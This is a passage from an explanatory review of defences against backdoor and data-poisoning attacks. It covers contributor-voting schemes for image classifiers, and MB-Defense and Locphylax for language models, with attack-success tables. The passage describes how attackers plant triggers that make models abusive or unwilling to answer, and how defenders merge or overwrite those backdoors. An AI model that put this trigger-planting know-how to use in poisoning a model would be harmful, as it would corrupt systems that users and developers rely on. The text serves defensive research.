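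Agent indexing also assumes that the attacker is the person who submits the triggered input. This is unrealistic for an attack on a traffic-sign network, where the attacker might stick a yellow note on a stop sign and a stranger's car would photograph it. The defender would then leave out any data the car's owner had contributed and keep the attacker's.

When the defender doesn't know who is behind an input, Datta and colleagues suggest comparing it with each contributor's data and leaving out the closest match, but they did not test this. Even in the basic version, a defender with 100 contributors has to train 100 models.

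Agent augmentation doesn't require the defender to identify any contributor, but it does rely on the defender's fake triggers resembling the real ones. In these games, the attackers and the defender generated their random pixels with the same program. A defender who trained a network to ignore random pixels would have less reason to expect it to ignore a photo filter. Backdoor adversarial training, the similar defence in the 2022 Oxford games, was also less effective.

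### Letting the contributors' models vote

In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) use contributor records without knowing who submits an input. They use semi-supervised learning to train a separate model for each contributor on that contributor's labelled images and everyone else's images with the labels removed. All the models then classify each new image, and a method for combining unreliable answers picks the final one.

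An attacker's false labels reach only one model. The other models receive the marked images without those labels, so they should not learn to connect the trigger with the attacker's label, and they should outvote the compromised model.

Dawson and colleagues tested datasets with five contributors, of whom one, two or three were attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data, marked every image with a clearly visible pattern and gave them all the same false label, which was different for each attacker. The table shows the results with three attackers. Accuracy on marked images is measured against the true labels, so a lower figure is better for the attacker.

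| Dataset | Ordinary network, clean images | Ordinary network, marked images | Voting models, clean images | Voting models, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% | 95.1% | 93.9% to 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 6.5% to 11.5% | 92.6% | 92.5% to 92.6% |
| GTSRB | 93.9% | 0.7% to 5.2% | 97.5% | 96.9% to 97.0% |

Two honest contributors could outvote three attackers because each attacker's labelled data contained only one label. A model trained on that data would probably give that label to every image, so the three compromised models would vote for three different classes. The two models trained on honest data would agree on the right class, which would win by two votes to one, or three to one if it was also an attacker's target.

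If the three attackers had agreed on a trigger and a label, they would have had three of the five votes, but Dawson and colleagues did not test this. Because these attackers each give all their images one label, they might not even need to agree on a trigger. If all three happened to pick the same target label, their models might vote for it on every image, with or without a trigger.

The voting models had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but Dawson and colleagues gave them a larger type of network and a stronger training method. The ordinary network was a ResNet-18 trained for 30 passes, so the comparison doesn't show that the defence itself preserves accuracy. On MNIST, the defence lowered clean accuracy by about four points with three attackers, and the results varied considerably between runs.

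The undefended networks are also more evidence that backdoors can coexist. On GTSRB, three attackers with different targets could each make the network classify nearly every image with their mark as their target after only 30 passes of training, about as many as in the 2022 Oxford games. However, each attacker poisoned 10% of the dataset, much more than in the Oxford games.

Training one model per contributor is practical with five hospitals, but not with a web dataset whose images come from millions of domains. A defender could group the domains, but an attacker with domains in several groups would then get several votes.

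### Recovering the correct answer

Even when an attack fails, the model may misclassify the marked image, as it usually did in the Oxford games. Datta and Shadbolt addressed this problem in a 2022 follow-up, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They built three defences using low-loss subspaces, which are connected sets of weight settings that all give a network low error. The defences were meant to increase accuracy against the true labels while lowering the attackers' success, and Datta and Shadbolt report that all three made models more robust to several attackers.

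This is a better aim than lowering ASR alone, because a car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous whether or not the error is the one an attacker chose. But most later studies of defences report only ASR and clean accuracy. An exception is the work on language models that measures whether a model still follows instructions when a trigger is present.

Later researchers mostly did not build on these early defences. When Alex and colleagues introduced BaDLoss in 2024, they compared it only with defences designed for a single attack, and did not test agent augmentation, agent indexing or the voting models. So there is no direct comparison between the defences that use contributor records and the one that uses loss records. Later work on language models did return to the idea of a defender adding triggers, but there the defender first plants a real backdoor and then removes it, instead of attaching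 correct answers to its triggers from the start.

### Merging the attacker's backdoor with the defender's

A defender could exploit the cross-activation and overwriting that Li and colleagues observed. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* presents MB-Defense, which uses cross-activation and is meant for developers who train language models on instruction data that an attacker may have poisoned.

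In the first stage, the developer adds four triggers to the data, the letter pairs "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt". Each appears in 1% of the examples and is paired with a fixed string of unrelated words as the response. The model trains on these examples along with the attacker's. The developer wants it to learn a general tendency to respond abnormally to triggers, shared by both sides' backdoors.

In the second stage, the developer breaks the habit, using 128 clean examples and copies of them that contain the four known triggers. The model trains to reduce

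error on clean examples − 0.1 × log σ(P(normal answer) / P(planted answer)),

where both probabilities are for a prompt containing one of the developer's triggers, and σ is a function that converts the ratio into a number between 0 and 1. The total falls as the model comes to prefer the normal answer. If the two backdoors have merged, this should disable the attacker's as well, even though the developer never learns what the attacker's trigger is.

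The researchers tested four kinds of trigger: a rare token, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and the writing style of another language model. The attacker poisoned 20% of the 52,000 training examples to make the model either abusive or unwilling to answer. The table gives the average ASR across the four triggers.

| Defence | Llama 2 (7B), abuse | Llama 2 (7B), refusal | Qwen 3 (8B), abuse | Qwen 3 (8B), refusal |
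|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 87.1% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ONION, which deletes words that look out of place | 62.6% | 75.5% | 56.6% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 67.0% | 77.7% | 46.8% | 46.9% |
| Fine-Mixing, which mixes in weights from a clean model | 33.1% | 65.5% | 15.6% | 20.3% |
| MB-Defense | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

MB-Defense did not exceed 3.7% in any of the 16 tests. However, the defended Qwen models responded properly to between 76.6% and 88.9% of ordinary test instructions, compared with 90.4% for a Qwen model trained on clean data. Much of that gap already existed in the poisoned models before the defence.

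There is also direct evidence that the two backdoors partly merged. After the first stage, the developer's triggers sometimes made the model refuse to answer, as the attacker intended, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the developer's strings of words. The triggers also shifted the model's internal representations in similar ways. On average, 25% to 37% of one side's shift lay in the main directions of the other's, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

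The number of triggers mattered when the researchers varied it in a smaller Qwen model with the abuse backdoor. One trigger stopped three of the four attacks but left the sentence-structure attack with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.1%. Four triggers kept the ASR of every attack at 0.5% or below. With six, the ASR rose again, to between 38.5% and 97.2%. The researchers suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond oddly to any odd pattern, and that the second stage no longer undoes this.

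This could be a serious weakness against several attackers, because they would add their own triggers. A developer who added the recommended four triggers to a dataset that already contained triggers from four attackers would be training a model on eight. The researchers say the case of several simultaneous attackers is untested. The jump between four and six triggers is also so abrupt that one bad training run could have caused it, so the experiment needs repeating in other models.

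### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

A developer who downloads a finished model can't add anything to its original training data. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a defence for this case, called Locphylax. The developer acts as a later attacker and tries to overwrite any backdoors already in the model.

The developer first fine-tunes the model on clean data and on two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", teaching it to respond to both with the same harmless reply, "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulls the model's final-layer representations of the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that the representation of the attacker's unknown trigger then moves towards them, and that this trigger also tends to produce the harmless reply. In the second stage, the developer trains the model to answer normally when the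 new triggers are present.

Lin and colleagues tested word, sentence and paragraph triggers in three models with seven or eight billion weights. These are the average attack success rates (ASRs) across the three trigger types.

| Defence | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation from a fine-tuned copy | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
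| PDB, which trains the model with a defensive backdoor | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax reduced the ASR to 4.4% on average, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than in the undefended models. According to the paper's abstract, Locphylax outperforms other methods by at least 28 percentage points, but Fine-Mixing averaged 18.5% in these tests, a difference of only 14 points. Locphylax also kept the ASR at 8.25% or below when the attacker planted the backdoor by editing the model's weights directly or by manipulating its feedback training.

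Lin and colleagues tested whether the old backdoor had come to depend on the new ones by disabling individual attention heads in the layers most important to each trigger. In a poisoned Qwen model, disabling one head reduced the original trigger's success by an average of 40%. After they planted the new triggers, the most important layer moved from the 18th to the 4th, where the new backdoors were concentrated, and disabling one head there reduced the original trigger's success by 94%. This is stronger evidence than the paper's plots of clustered representations because it comes from changing the model and measuring the effect.

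#### Comparing the two

MB-Defense left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.9% across its 16 tests, compared with 4.4% for Locphylax. But the two papers used different models, tasks and attacks. Both also tested another defense, Fine-Mixing, which allows a rough comparison. Fine-Mixing left an ASR of 33.6% in the MB-Defense tests and 18.5% in the Locphylax tests, so MB-Defense improved on it by more than Locphylax did, apparently against harder attacks. Locphylax affected ordinary performance less, though its main test was sentiment classification, which is easier to preserve than the ability to follow varied instructions.

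A defender has to use MB-Defense as part of the training that introduces the poison, but can use Locphylax to repair a model that someone else has already trained. Neither method requires the defender to know the trigger or what it does.

Every poisoned model in these experiments contained one attacker's backdoor. If a model had several backdoors, the defender's triggers would have to merge with or overwrite all of them. The backdoors that survived in Bouger and colleagues' models suggest that this won't always happen. But Bouger and colleagues weren't trying to remove every backdoor at once, so a defence designed to do so might work better. Running both defences on a model with eight backdoors that have different goals would be a straightforward test.
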